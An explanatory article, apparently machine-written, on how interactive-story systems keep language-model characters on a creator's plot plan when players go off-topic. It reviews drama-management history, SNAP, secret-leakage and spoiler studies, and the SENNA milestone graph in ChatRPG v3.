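# Keeping language-model characters on a creator's story plan when players go off-topic

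## What it means to keep a language model on a story plan

In an interactive story, a player decides what one of the characters says and does. When a large language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) runs the story, the player can type anything, and the model writes the other characters' replies. A creator has usually written a story plan beforehand, which the player has not read. The plan states what must happen, in what order, and what the player may learn at each point. Keeping the model on the plan means getting the planned events to happen in order, whatever the player types.

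*SNAP* (Bang, Kim and Oh, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a scene from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. SpongeBob and his colleague Squidward need a ride to deliver a pizza. The player is SpongeBob, and the model writes Squidward's lines. In the original story, SpongeBob does a bizarre dance in the road to get a truck driver's attention, but the driver speeds up and nearly runs him over. The player instead types that the truck has stopped. In one version, Squidward is relieved and suggests asking the driver for a lift. In the other, he pulls SpongeBob back in alarm and tells him that the truck didn't stop and nearly hit him.

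The first reply works well as conversation because it takes up what the player said and proposes a next step. But it also puts the pair in a truck, so any later scenes that need them stranded by the road can no longer happen. The second reply flatly contradicts the player, which is a drawback, but it preserves the planned event. The usual measure of success here is adherence, the degree to which the played story contains the planned events in the planned order. The first reply reads well but fails on adherence, so a creator cannot detect the failure by checking the quality of the prose.

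### What the model works from

A language model on its own only continues text. It becomes an agent when software gives it a role and passes it each new event, so that it acts turn after turn. The model bases each reply on its training and the prompt, which is the text the software sends it. Squidward's prompt might contain a description of his personality, the story plan, the conversation so far and the player's latest line. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can process at once. The model retains nothing between replies, so the software resends the conversation each time with the new line added.

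The plan therefore reaches the model as text alongside the player's words, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the plan when the two conflict. The model can also reveal anything in the prompt in its reply. Bang and colleagues observe that models given the full story readily answer questions about events that have not happened yet, so their system shows the model only the current scene and a plan for it.

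Every reply has two jobs. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, who built a test from 100 film synopses, describe them as reaction and steering. To react is to acknowledge what the player did and give it consequences in the story. To steer is to lead the player towards the next planned event. Their test enforces both: a narrator may block an action, but it must acknowledge the attempt and explain the outcome, and a reply that ignores the player counts as a failure. (The best model they tried had broken its story within twenty turns in most sessions, against a simulated player built to cause trouble.)

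A redirection is a reply that answers an off-plan turn and leads the player back to the plan, sometimes in a single sentence. When the player in the pizza story asks why they don't just take a taxi, Squidward answers that Mr. Krabs, their employer, wouldn't want to pay for one, so they are stuck with the boat.

### Five kinds of off-plan turn

An off-plan turn is any player input the plan doesn't cover. The mildest kind is an unrelated remark, such as when the player starts talking about a film they saw last night halfway through a pizza delivery. The story doesn't have to change, and the main risk is that the conversation stays on the film for the next ten turns and the delivery stalls.

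A question about a later event or another place is risky because the character may answer it. If the player asks what the customer's house looks like, Squidward should not be able to say, because he has never been there. But a model with the whole story in its prompt can describe the house in detail. This is premature disclosure, in which the player learns of an event, place or secret before the plan allows it.

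Players also try to skip ahead. Ma and colleagues call these attempts speedruns, the gaming term for racing through a game, and give two examples. In one, the player asks outright to "skip to the ending where the villain is arrested". In the other, based on *Iron Man*, the film's plot needs the hero to be wounded and captured, but the player uses advanced gadgets to avoid capture. The second is harder to refuse because the player stays inside the story and does something the hero might plausibly do.

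Players also make claims that contradict established facts. For example, the narrator has said that the only key is inside the locked room, and the player replies, "I already took the key yesterday". Ma and colleagues report that many models accept this and change the story's past without saying so. The truck line is similar, except that in the exchange Bang and colleagues print, the player has not yet learned what the truck did. The claim conflicts with the creator's plan, but the player cannot see that plan and may think the claim is a helpful contribution. This difference matters for how a character should respond.

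The last kind is a sensible action nobody planned for. *Proactive Mediation in Plan-Based Narrative Environments* (Harris, 2005) gives the example of a player in a crime story who hears about car-jackings on the radio and locks her car. The plan needed a thief to steal it, so she has broken the story by taking it seriously. The taxi question, which Bang and colleagues label off-topic, also belongs here, because a taxi is a reasonable way to deliver a pizza. A character who treated the suggestion as a distraction would seem obtuse.

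### What earlier researchers called the problem

Much of this vocabulary is older than language models. *Emergent Narrative, Social Immersion and "Storification"* (Aylett, 2000) discusses a project that moved the Teletubbies, characters from a children's television programme, into a three-dimensional virtual world. On television, a script fixes everything and the audience watches. Keeping that script unchanged in a virtual world would remove the user's freedom to move about and interact, which is what distinguishes it from television, but if users have that freedom, nothing ensures that events will form a satisfying story. Aylett called this the "narrative paradox" and described it as already well known. Aylett explored dropping the fixed plot and letting a story emerge from the characters' drives and relationships, much as drama emerges from a football match, but conceded that a story might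 not emerge, just as many football matches are boring.

The term is still in use, though its meaning has shifted. *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between the player's agency, meaning the power to act and affect the story, and the control of an experience manager, the part of the system that decides what happens next. Control is different from coherence. If the truck had stopped, the story could have continued coherently as one about two people who got a lift, but it would not have been the creator's story. Giving the player a particular story is harder than giving them any good story.

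Some creators need players to stay on the plan. In *Dynamic Experience Management in Virtual Worlds for Entertainment, Education, and Training*, Riedl, Stern and colleagues (2008) introduced the experience manager. It generalised the drama manager, an earlier kind of program that guided players towards a dramatic story, so that the term also covered teaching. One of their two prototypes trained soldiers in skills such as leadership and cultural awareness. A trainee who wanders away from the situation that exercises a skill does not practise it, even if the detour is absorbing.

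In *Managing interaction between users and agents in a multi-agent storytelling environment*, Riedl, Saretto and Young (2003) gave the field its standard way of classifying what players do. Harris, who wrote his thesis under Young, explains the method. A planning program represents the story as a set of steps. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it can occur, and effects, which hold afterwards. A causal link from step A to step B, labelled with a condition e, means that A makes e true and B needs e to be true. If the player makes e false after A and before B, B can no longer take place.

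Harris's example is Indiana Jones in a temple. The plan has him fill a bag with sand, swap it for an idol on a booby-trapped pedestal, and leave. A player action falls into one of three classes:

- A constituent action matches a step of the plan. The player fills the bag with sand.
- A consistent action is not in the plan, but none of its effects undoes a causal link. The player walks over to a colleague and asks his opinion. Harris says that most player actions are of this sort.
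- An exceptional action has at least one effect that breaks a link. The player grabs the idol bare-handed, although the planned swap needs the idol on its pedestal and the trap unsprung.

Only exceptional actions call for a response, and the system can respond in two ways. Intervention replaces the player's action with a similar one that lacks the harmful effect. As Indiana reaches for the idol, the colleague seizes his wrist and warns him about the trap. Young and Riedl's *Towards an Architecture for Intelligent Control of Narrative in Interactive Virtual Worlds*, also from 2003, describes a player who tries to turn a dial to a setting that might overload a nuclear reactor, but the dial jams. Accommodation lets the action stand and changes the rest of the plan to include it. Indiana takes the idol, the trap releases a boulder, and he runs out of the temple just ahead of it. That is a small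 revision, but if the plan had also required a second treasure from the same temple, the boulder would now block the entrance, and the planner would have to find Indiana another way in.

Young and Riedl's planner searched for possible exceptions before the story began, and weighed the computation a new plan would need against the damage an intervention might do to the player's sense of agency. More recent accounts prefer accommodation, which means fitting the player's action into a new plan. *Structure, Agency, and Improvisation in Human-Led Digital Interactive Narrative Exercises* (Fisher, Siler and Ware, 2025) describes intervention as what a manager does when accommodation isn't possible. If the player tries to kill a character the plan needs, the manager can let the character die and give the role to another one. If it can't, it makes the attack miss. Harris gives a good reason to prefer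 accommodation, because an intervention can come after the player has put a lot of effort into an ending the system was never going to allow. For example, a player might besiege a castle, capture its lord and try to kill him, only for the sword to miss again and again.

### From fixed commands to free typing

These distinctions only partly apply to language models. The planning systems relied on a fixed list of possible actions, each with its effects written out. A player could shoot someone or open a vault, but couldn't announce that a truck had stopped. A typed sentence has no such list of effects, so a system has to work out what the sentence would change before it can check whether that change threatens the plan.

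Questions are also no longer always harmless. Harris used asking a colleague's opinion as an example of a harmless action, but when a language model writes the colleague's answer, that answer can give away the ending.

In Façade, an interactive drama that Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern released in 2005, the player visits a couple whose marriage is failing and can type anything to either of them. The program had only a shallow grasp of language, and reduced each line to a rough type of conversational act, such as agreement or criticism. The drama consisted of short pieces of action that its makers called beats. Harris explains that each beat held instructions for how the characters should react to various player actions, and for how the player's behaviour would change the likelihood of later beats. A drama manager chose the next beat so that the tension rose and fell along an intended arc.

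An unexpected line thus drew a prepared reaction, sometimes a poorly fitting one, and the evening went on. Writing the content of every beat in advance took work, but it also provided some safety. Façade's couple could misunderstand the player, but they could not reveal a secret that nobody had written for them. A language model can make sense of nearly any line, and it answers with text that no author has seen.

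### Staying on plan and staying in character

A model can depart from the planned story while its character remains recognisable. Bang and colleagues use this point to set their work apart from earlier research on language-model characters, which concentrated on keeping a character consistent. Riedl and Young (2004) had already named plot coherence and character believability as two properties of a story in *An Intent-Driven Planner for Multi-Agent Story Generation*. The Squidward who accepts the lift still wants to get the pizza delivered. Viewers of the cartoon might find him a little too cheerful, but a check on personality alone could easily pass his reply even though it loses the planned event.

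Conversely, a system can preserve the plan by making a character act inconsistently. In another of Harris's examples, a story of corporate espionage, the system repairs a threatened plan by having the boss climb the stairs to the seventh floor. He normally takes the elevator, and Harris admits that the boss has no obvious reason to do otherwise.

Some errors break both the story plan and the character. If Squidward describes the inside of a house he has never visited, he reveals something too early and uses knowledge he could not have, so a test of what the character ought to know would catch the error. The same test might well miss an error about whether the truck stopped, because Squidward is standing at the roadside and could have seen it.

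Characterization can also help keep the story on plan. If Squidward had turned down the taxi by insisting that the delivery had to go by boat, he would have kept to the plan but revealed to the player that there was one. Mr. Krabs's reluctance to spend money is a reason from inside the story, so the player can accept it without suspecting that the boat was compulsory.

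## Limiting the model to the current scene and a plan for it

A creator who doesn't want a character to give away the ending can tell the model to keep it secret or leave it out of the prompt. A model can't repeat text it has never received, however the player phrases the question, whereas an instruction to keep a secret has to work on every turn. Including a plan for the current scene gives the model a specific event to lead the player back to when the player goes off-topic.

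Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, measured how often a secret leaks when it stays in the prompt with a label marking it as something the character can't know. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about where a mirror is hidden. A character who doesn't know the language overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. To separate leaks from lucky guesses, Zhang wrote every scene twice, changing only the hidden object and place. The score, net use, is the share of replies that name the scene's own secret minus the share that name the secret from the other version. A model that only guesses will name both equally often and score zero, while one that always repeats the secret will score 100 points.

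Eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) averaged 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 for speech out of earshot. When asked directly whether the character could follow the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, but then let the character repeat it.

In a second experiment, which added unseen actions and private messages, net use averaged 60.7 points. Zhang then replaced the inaccessible content in the prompt with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Net use fell to zero, and the characters still used the facts they were allowed to use. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leak, but in the four models Zhang tested this way, characters then mentioned the visible part of the event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the substitute was used.

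The best commercial models need this restriction less. Five of the six that Zhang tried rarely leaked, and GPT-6 Sol never exceeded one point. But changing the layout and wording of the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage from zero to 21 points. An instruction might be enough for a creator with a strong model, but the creator would have to test it again after every change of format.

Zhang's scenes are short, and their secrets are things a character failed to perceive, which is not quite the same as events that haven't happened yet. Still, it seems safe to extend the findings to future events. In the film test by Ma and colleagues, the narrator's prompt contained all the plot steps in order, and one recurring failure was a character naming the villain before the evidence had appeared in the story.

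### How SNAP runs a scene

SNAP, the system behind the SpongeBob example, combines withholding with planning. Bang and colleagues divide the creator's story into cells of about ten sentences. For each cell, the model receives that cell's part of the story, character descriptions, a summary of what has happened so far, and the player's lines as they arrive, but nothing from later cells.

GPT-4o then writes five candidate plans for the cell. Each plan is a sequence of subplans, and each subplan has an objective (what should happen in that step), details (the locations, objects and actions it requires) and constraints (what the characters should or shouldn't reveal yet). For the scene with the truck, a subplan might have the objective "the driver refuses to stop", details that put Squidward at the roadside and SpongeBob dancing in the road, and a constraint that nobody mentions another way to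 travel.

Zhang's results point to a weakness in this kind of constraint. To tell the model to withhold a secret, the plan may have to name it, which puts the secret back in the prompt. Cells keep everything beyond roughly the next ten sentences out of the prompt, but within those ten sentences SNAP still relies on the model following an instruction.

A filter picks the plan with the highest score, and a second GPT-4o model, the dialogue agent, plays the character. It works through the subplans in order. When the player goes off-topic, it acknowledges the remark, answers briefly and steers the conversation back. Once it judges the scene complete, it outputs an end-of-dialogue marker. BART, a smaller model trained to summarise everyday conversations, then condenses the dialogue into key events, the characters' emotional states and anything unresolved, and this summary goes into the next cell.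 Between cells, the creator can also adjust the coming plan to suit what the player has done.

If the agent emits the marker too soon, the rest of the scene never happens, and if the agent emits it too late, the characters have nothing left to do. Bang and colleagues don't report how often the marker came at the right moment.

### Choosing among five plans

The filter computes a weighted sum for each candidate:

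score = 0.289 × coherence + 0.354 × connectivity + 0.357 × personality

Coherence is how closely the plan's meaning matches the piece of story it should cover. SNAP measures it with BERTScore, a program that compares two texts word by word using a language model's internal representations. Connectivity is how logically one subplan leads to the next, and personality is how well the plan suits the characters. SNAP measures both with G-Eval, in which a language model assigns the scores.

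BERTScore normally runs up to 1, and G-Eval marks often run from 1 to 5. Bang and colleagues don't say whether they put the three parts on a common scale before adding them up, which matters. For example, suppose there are two plans for the truck scene that suit the characters equally well. Plan A stays close to the original, with the dance and the near miss. Plan B has the pair flag down a passing bus, which isn't in the story but makes the sequence slightly smoother.

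| | Coherence (0 to 1) | Connectivity (1 to 5) | Personality (1 to 5) | Score from raw marks | Score with all parts on 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.92 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.110 | 0.799 |
| Plan B | 0.62 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.200 | 0.757 |

With raw marks, plan A scores 0.266 + 1.416 + 1.428 = 3.110 and plan B scores 0.179 + 1.593 + 1.428 = 3.200, so the filter picks plan B, the bus. Rescaling turns a mark of 4 into 0.75 and 4.5 into 0.875, and the filter then picks plan A, which keeps the creator's scene. Using raw marks would be a serious flaw, because coherence is the only part of the score that compares the plan with the story. With raw marks, one extra mark for connectivity would add 0.354, more than raising coherence from 0 to 1 would.

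The weights matter less than their three decimal places suggest. They come from applying principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of measures along which a sample varies most, to 500 random examples. This method does not measure whether high-scoring plans kept players on the story. When the measures are put on a common scale, the weighted score is also close to a plain average. The filter always takes the best of five plans, so it will accept a poor one when all five are poor.

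### What happened when the cells were removed

Bang and colleagues ran an ablation, which takes one part out of a system to see what that part contributed. They drew 13 plots at random from Wikiplot, a collection of more than 112,000, and had two language-model characters talk their way through each, so the player was simulated. GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5 on four measures: continuity (a smooth flow of time and place), non-redundancy (no repeated dialogue), information appropriateness (facts come out at the right time), and linearity (the story keeps its direction after a diversion).

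| Version | Continuity | Non-redundancy | Information appropriateness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | 4.510 | 3.800 | 3.378 | 4.783 |
| SNAP without cells | 3.714 | 3.040 | 3.546 | 4.850 |
| Plain GPT-4o | 3.819 | 3.171 | 2.496 | 4.910 |

Removing the cells lowered the scores for continuity and non-redundancy by about 0.8 each, a large drop on a five-point scale, but raised information appropriateness from 3.378 to 3.546. The increase fits poorly with Bang and colleagues' argument that limiting the context to the current cell is what prevents the model from revealing later events. If that were the main effect, removing the cells should have made the timing of information worse.

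The plan already lists what to hold back, so the cells may have had little left to prevent, which would explain a tie but not a drop. The drop could come from the measure, since "the right time" covers facts revealed too late as well as too early, and a character with only ten sentences to draw on may fail to tell the player something when it is due. The drop may also be chance. The gap is 0.168, and SNAP's own scores on this measure range from 3.207 to 3.650 across the 13 stories. Bang and colleagues give no story-by-story figures for the version without cells, so the two versions can't be compared on each story.

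The set-up also makes this a weak test of the claim. Bang and colleagues describe such simulations as cooperative, and a cooperative partner has little reason to ask what the customer's house looks like. A direct test would ask both versions questions about later scenes and count the disclosures. Until someone runs that test on SNAP, the argument that a model can't reveal what it hasn't seen rests on logic alone, because these figures don't support it. Any improvement in the timing of information here came from the plan.

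Bang and colleagues call plans the primary control mechanism and say that the plan-based approach improves substantially on plain GPT-4o even without cells. Their table supports this on one of four measures, information appropriateness, which rose from 2.496 to 3.546 with the plan alone. The plan without cells scored slightly below plain GPT-4o on continuity, non-redundancy and linearity. The large gains in continuity and non-redundancy appear only when cells are also used.

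The table also doesn't show the effect of cells alone, because no version had cells without a plan. Removing the cells probably made the plan less detailed too, since a plan for a whole plot can't be as detailed as one for ten sentences. Some of the lost continuity may therefore come from the coarser plan rather than from the change in what the model could see.

The percentage attached to the claim also doesn't match the table. Bang and colleagues report the largest gain, in information appropriateness, as 31.8%, but the gain over plain GPT-4o calculated from the averages is 42.1% for the plan alone and 35.3% for the full system. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the finding, and the correct figure for the plan alone is higher than the one they report.

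### Stories the model already knows

A model may be able to fill in later scenes that the prompt leaves out if it learned the story in training. SNAP's example is an episode of a very popular cartoon, and its 13 test plots include ones labelled Buffy and Simpsons.

*Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to train the excess knowledge out of a model. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small language model for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Julius Caesar and Hermione Granger, on invented scenes from the character's life. They added fewer than 100 "protective scenes" per character, in which someone presses the character about things he or she couldn't know and the character responds with puzzlement. When an interviewer asked Beethoven how to write a sorting program in Python, the version trained without protective scenes answered the question,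 while the version trained with them said it didn't understand and asked for an explanation.

The evidence for the protective scenes is mostly examples like asking Beethoven about Python. That is an easy case because the model only has to recognize that programming is foreign to Beethoven's life. A player's question about the next chapter is harder to recognize as off-limits because it uses the right names, places and relationships.

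*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests that harder case. It has 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series, including *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games*, who are placed at particular moments in their stories. Some questions are about the future. First-year Harry, for instance, must not know about the flying car he will take to school the following year. Others are about past events the character did or didn't witness, so a character who denies everything will also fail.

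GPT-4o, told not to mention anything later than the chosen moment, handled 46% of the questions about the future correctly. Ahn and colleagues then tried retrieval, in which software searches the books for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Restricting the search to passages from before the chosen moment raised the figure only to 51%. GPT-4o had evidently learned the plots in training, and limiting the prompt couldn't remove that knowledge.

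Withholding later scenes still helped GPT-4 Turbo somewhat. With no retrieval, it answered 46.5% of questions about future events correctly. Searching the full books cut this to 33.5%, and stopping the search at the chosen moment raised it to 50%. Putting later scenes into the prompt lowered accuracy even though they were probably already in the model's training data.

A separate check on each question worked much better. Before the character answered, the same model had to identify the book and chapter the question referred to. If that point lay in the character's future, the software added a note to that effect, with an instruction not to answer. GPT-4o's score on future questions rose to 94.5%. The prompt had always included a general instruction to avoid the future, so the gain came from checking each question individually. But accuracy on questions about past events the character had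 witnessed fell from 90% to 83%, because the check sometimes mistook past events for future ones. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 47.5% on future questions even with the check.

Later systems build the time limit into the search. *Living the Novel* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* into a database that places every person, relationship and event on the story's timeline. The reader picks a moment with a slider, and the software removes anything later before it reaches the model. On 100 questions about future events, the system with this filter avoided spoilers 87.2% of the time, and a version whose characters had also had special training did so 90.8% of the time. Versions without the filter, and GPT-4o, scored between 26.8% and 42.2%.

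The gate guarantees that the search returns no later passages, provided the dates in the database are right. Huang and colleagues say that it guarantees fidelity to the timeline "by construction", but about one spoiler question in ten still went wrong. A likely cause is that the model knew the plot from its training, since the novel is so well known, though wrong dates or errors by the judge could also have contributed. The test covered a single novel with a fixed timeline, which the reader could move along but not alter. In a story that the player can change, the software would also have to work out what point the player had reached.

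A time limit treats all characters alike, but two people in the same scene can know different things. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each fact a list of the characters who could know it because they took part, watched, belonged to the right organisation or shared general knowledge. They tested this with 4,386 questions on eight novels. The character should have been able to answer 2,442 of these and should have declined the rest. With the lists, characters correctly declined 81.2% of the time. With the same facts but the lists ignored, this fell to 49.8%.

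A control in their study rules out the explanation that characters simply refuse more when they have fewer facts. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the lists at random, correct refusals stayed fairly high, at 77.2%, but correct answers dropped from 68.1% to 30.5% because the characters now lacked facts they should have known. The method therefore depends on careful labelling. The researchers checked their labels against the novels, and a creator would have to do the same for each new story. Even with checked labels, the characters answered nearly a fifth of the questions they should have refused. Tang and colleagues note that such facts can also reach a character through the model's training.

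Removing names from the text is another way to keep that knowledge out. In *ACTOR*, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) removed book titles and character names from their training and test material so that models couldn't recognise the story. Their best model still picked a character's real next action from four options 86% of the time, which suggests that a model can play a character without knowing who the character is. A creator adapting a famous story could also remove the names and have software restore them before the player reads the reply, though this would help less if the plot is recognisable without them.

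An original story avoids most of this difficulty because the model can't have read it. Zhang used invented characters in the scenes where filtering brought leaks to zero, so that no model could draw on earlier knowledge of them. Limiting the prompt therefore nearly solves the problem for a new story, but only partly solves it for SpongeBob.

### What a short scene leaves out

Even with an original story, a model that sees only the current scene can't prepare for later ones. Suppose the housekeeper turns out to be the thief in the last scene. A human author would have her hesitate over a question about her keys in the second scene. A model that has only the second scene has no reason to make her hesitate, and may well have her answer so frankly that the ending no longer makes sense. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), an essay on why fiction is hard for language models, describes a good plot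 as both surprising and, in retrospect, inevitable. It argues that a model writing in a single pass doesn't compare several complete plots and choose the one that best meets this standard.

Showing the model the entire story wouldn't necessarily fix this. The same essay points out that current systems are much less reliable when understanding depends on evidence scattered across a whole novel. It would be better to let the planner read everything and the character read only the planner's instructions. The plan for the second scene could then say that the housekeeper avoids talking about her keys, without saying why. SNAP's planner, however, works from one cell at a time, so any foreshadowing has to be in those ten sentences already or come from the creator.

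The same narrow view makes it hard to protect things that later scenes will need. Suppose the player throws a rope into a river, and the rope is essential three cells later. The older planning systems would have flagged the throw as a threat because a causal link connected the rope to the later step. Nothing in the current cell shows that the rope matters, and a cooperative character might even approve of the throw. Again, a planner with the whole story could add a constraint ("the rope stays with the group") that protects the later event without describing it.

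Even when the model sees only the current scene, character descriptions can bring in later parts of the story. SNAP supplies each cell with the characters' traits and backgrounds. If the creator wrote these with the finished story in mind, a man who becomes generous in the last chapter may already be generous in the first. A quiz about his knowledge would miss this problem because he reveals no facts from later chapters. *ArcANE* (2026) identifies this as a gap in earlier tests, which mostly checked factual recall or a choice among fixed options at a given point in a story. It examines the character's behaviour at that point instead. Changing the descriptions from cell to cell would be the natural precaution.

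Only the summary carries the player's own contributions from one cell to the next. If the player promised Squidward half the tip and the summariser left it out, the model playing Squidward will have no record of it in the next scene. Bang and colleagues don't test their summaries separately, but in a related experiment, Ma and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with HiAgent, which uses the same model and compresses its earlier history into summaries. Conflicts with the required plot ended 26% of the plain model's sessions and 4% of HiAgent's. For replies that ignored what the player had just done, the figures were 13% and 38%.

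Ma and colleagues think that compression turns a player's concrete actions into vague descriptions, which the narrator then fails to act on. Part of the rise in ignored input comes from longer sessions. Each session stopped at its first confirmed conflict, so a system that avoids one kind of error runs longer and has more turns in which to make another. HiAgent's sessions averaged 30 turns, compared with 22. But session length doesn't explain the whole rise, because the rate of ignored input per 100 turns still doubled, from about 0.6 to 1.3. HiAgent's summaries work differently from SNAP's, but a creator who relies on summaries would do well to keep a separate, word-for-word list of the player's promises, possessions and choices.

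## Tracking the story outside the model and checking each player action

Recording the story's progress in software outside the model is a more ambitious version of keeping a separate list of the player's promises and possessions. The model receives this record on each turn, so it doesn't have to work out the progress from the conversation. The system can also use the record to block actions that the plan doesn't yet allow. For example, if the plan requires players to beat the wolf before reaching the ruins, and the record shows that the wolf is alive, the system can refuse a trip to the ruins before the model writes about it.

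### Why the transcript is a poor record

A transcript records everything that has happened, but it doesn't state the current situation. To know whether the player still has the rope, a model has to find every mention of the rope and apply the changes in order. Peng, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this skill by itself in *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing*. One test used a simplified version of the Mario video games, in which Mario changes form when he picks up a mushroom or a flower, or when an enemy hits him. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it received the rules, Mario's starting form and up to ten events, and had to name his final form.

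Accuracy fell as the list of events grew. A short program that stored the current form and updated it after each event made no mistakes. Asking the models to reason step by step recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it took about 25 times as long as the program, and the reasoning mostly imitated the program.

The program's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle stories, because the correct answers came from the same rules the program used. In a story, something first has to read the player's sentence and decide what happened. Peng and colleagues also tested the program on predicting a character's next action in 5,141 scenes from series such as *A Game of Thrones*, where it relied on a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about each scene. Its advantage there was small. For main characters, tracking their states with the program scored 82.65 out of 100, compared with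 81.10 for a model that had only a description of the character.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *World Agent*, provide better evidence for keeping a record outside the model. They asked models to predict how a simulated world would change, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the models had only loose descriptions of the world's rules and weren't told what had actually happened, their score fell from 0.27 early in a run to 0.04 late in it. When software gave them the true state after each step, the score fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. The tasks differed somewhat, because in the second one the models also chose actions, but the difference in how fast the scores fell is large.

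In another part of the study, the models had to update the record themselves as a story arrived in instalments. They averaged 69% to 81% on the events and objects the story required, but only 51% to 74% on causes and timing. Suppose a courier brings a card to a gate, and a guard uses it to open the gate. A model might record that the gate is open but leave out the courier handing over the card. If that handover is a planned event, the story is missing it, and nobody could tell from the final state.

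### SENNA's graph of milestones

SENNA tracks a creator's planned story outside the model. It is part of ChatRPG v3, a 2025 text game in which language models act as the game master, who narrates and referees a tabletop role-playing game. The previous version, v2, let players make up their own adventures and often accepted actions that contradicted or skipped central events. In v3, the creator uploads a written adventure, and SENNA is meant to keep the player on it.

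SENNA stores the adventure as a graph of milestones, such as meeting a character or finding a place, joined by arrows. Each milestone is undiscovered, ongoing or completed. An arrow shows that one milestone must come before another, and it carries yes-or-no questions that must all be answered yes before the player can move on. In the developers' example, the questions on the arrow from the wolf to the ruins are whether the player has defeated the wolf and whether they have discovered the tracks to the ruins. The graph records progress, not location, so walking back to the inn doesn't change it.

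Five agents share the work, each a language model with its own instructions:

- The Scribe runs once, before play. It reads the adventure in batches and builds the graph, adding a branch only where the player gets a meaningful choice.
- The Examiner reads what the player types and rules on whether it can happen.
- The Navigator updates the graph when an action moves the story on.
- The Narrator writes the text that the player reads.
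- The Archivist records new or changed characters and places.

### One action, three verdicts

Suppose the player is in some ancient ruins, at the locked door of a hidden chamber, and types, "I insert the key into the locked door." The Examiner receives the graph and a summary of the game so far, and it can search the adventure for details. The summary shows that the player got the key from a guardian, so the Examiner returns "allowed" and gives that reason.

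The Navigator then tries to open the way to the chamber. This triggers a separate check: a language model answers each question on the arrow. If every answer is yes, the software marks the ruins as completed and the chamber as ongoing. The Narrator receives the verdict, the reason and the change to the graph, and describes the door swinging open. Finally, the Archivist adds the chamber to its list of places.

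The same sentence could get a different verdict at another point in the game. If the player has picked up the wrong key, the Examiner would probably return "conditionally allowed", which lets the player try but usually makes the attempt fail. The Narrator might say that the key jams in the lock, and the chamber stays undiscovered. If the player has never found a key, the verdict should be "disallowed", which covers actions that skip part of the plot or contradict established facts. The Narrator then has to refuse the action within the story, perhaps by having the player search an empty pocket.

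The Examiner therefore guards against players who rewrite the facts. In another of the developers' examples, the player says, "I suddenly realize that I am talking to the king's brother." The Examiner searches the adventure, finds that the king is an only child, and rejects the claim. *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM* (2026) describes a manager that works on the same principle, treating whatever the player types as only a proposal until the manager has compared it with the state of the world.

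### Twelve players in a brewery

Twelve people, all with experience of tabletop role-playing games, each played *A Most Potent Brew* for 75 minutes. The developers had adapted this published Dungeons & Dragons adventure for one player. The adventure begins with rats in a brewery's cellar. A hole in the cellar wall leads to a puzzle, a giant spider and a shrunken wizard called Thistlewhip. He is trapped in a jar and needs a potion from the storeroom. The game ends when the player reports back to a character called Glowkindle.

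The developers checked each game against 19 statements that had to be true, such as "The player discovers the hole in the cellar wall". Sixteen of these were true in every game they applied to, and 218 of the 224 individual checks (97%) passed. In three games, Thistlewhip behaved differently from the written adventure. One player never learned that he needed the potion, and two never reached the storeroom.

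Those two players can't have found the potion in the storeroom, yet both games reached the planned ending. The developers left them out when counting who found the potion, so that row of their results shows ten out of ten instead of ten out of twelve. The graph is supposed to prevent players from skipping steps like this. Perhaps the Scribe never made the potion a condition of the ending, or perhaps one of the checks wrongly let the players through. The developers don't say which, but they could find out from the saved graph, which is an advantage over a model whose only record is the conversation.

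Optional content appeared less reliably. Only six of the twelve players came across the well room, a side area with giant centipedes. The developers consider this normal for an interactive story, but they also found that the system favoured branches with more content and often kept players away from optional ones.

The 97% is weaker evidence for the graph than it looks. The same adventure was never run without the graph, it was nearly linear, and the players had no particular reason to sabotage it. The statements also mostly covered whether something had happened, and rarely whether it had happened at the right point. *From Emergence to Planning* (Senanayake, 2025) proposes a stricter measure called "landmark adherence", the share of required plot points, which planning researchers call landmarks, that the story achieves in the planned order. The measure comes from a doctoral proposal that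 has no results yet, but it would suit SENNA, whose software could easily log when each milestone changes status.

Players rated v3 lower than an earlier group had rated v2 on several measures, all on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Average rating | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2.67 | 2.03 |
| Story adapted to my choices | 2.27 | 1.83 |
| Engaging characters | 1.92 | 1.58 |
| Immersion | 2.42 | 2.11 |
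| Coherent story | 2.25 | 2.08 |
| Satisfied with the game | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Likely to play again | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Autonomy fell the most, which makes sense when players move from inventing an adventure to following someone else's. One player felt forced to kill the spider because the game offered no other way past it. But different people rated the two versions, so some of the gap may come from who took part. The ratings for v3 are still clearly positive, and players were just as willing to play again. The rating for a coherent story didn't rise, which is more surprising because the graph was meant to help with that. Players can't see the plan, so they may not notice when the game follows it.

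### The unchecked Narrator

In some games, v3 named important characters before the story had introduced them. The developers suspect that this premature disclosure reduced immersion. The Narrator's instructions strictly forbid any reference to undiscovered milestones, but its prompt contains the whole graph, including those milestones, and it can search the full adventure. This arrangement failed in Zhang's experiments.

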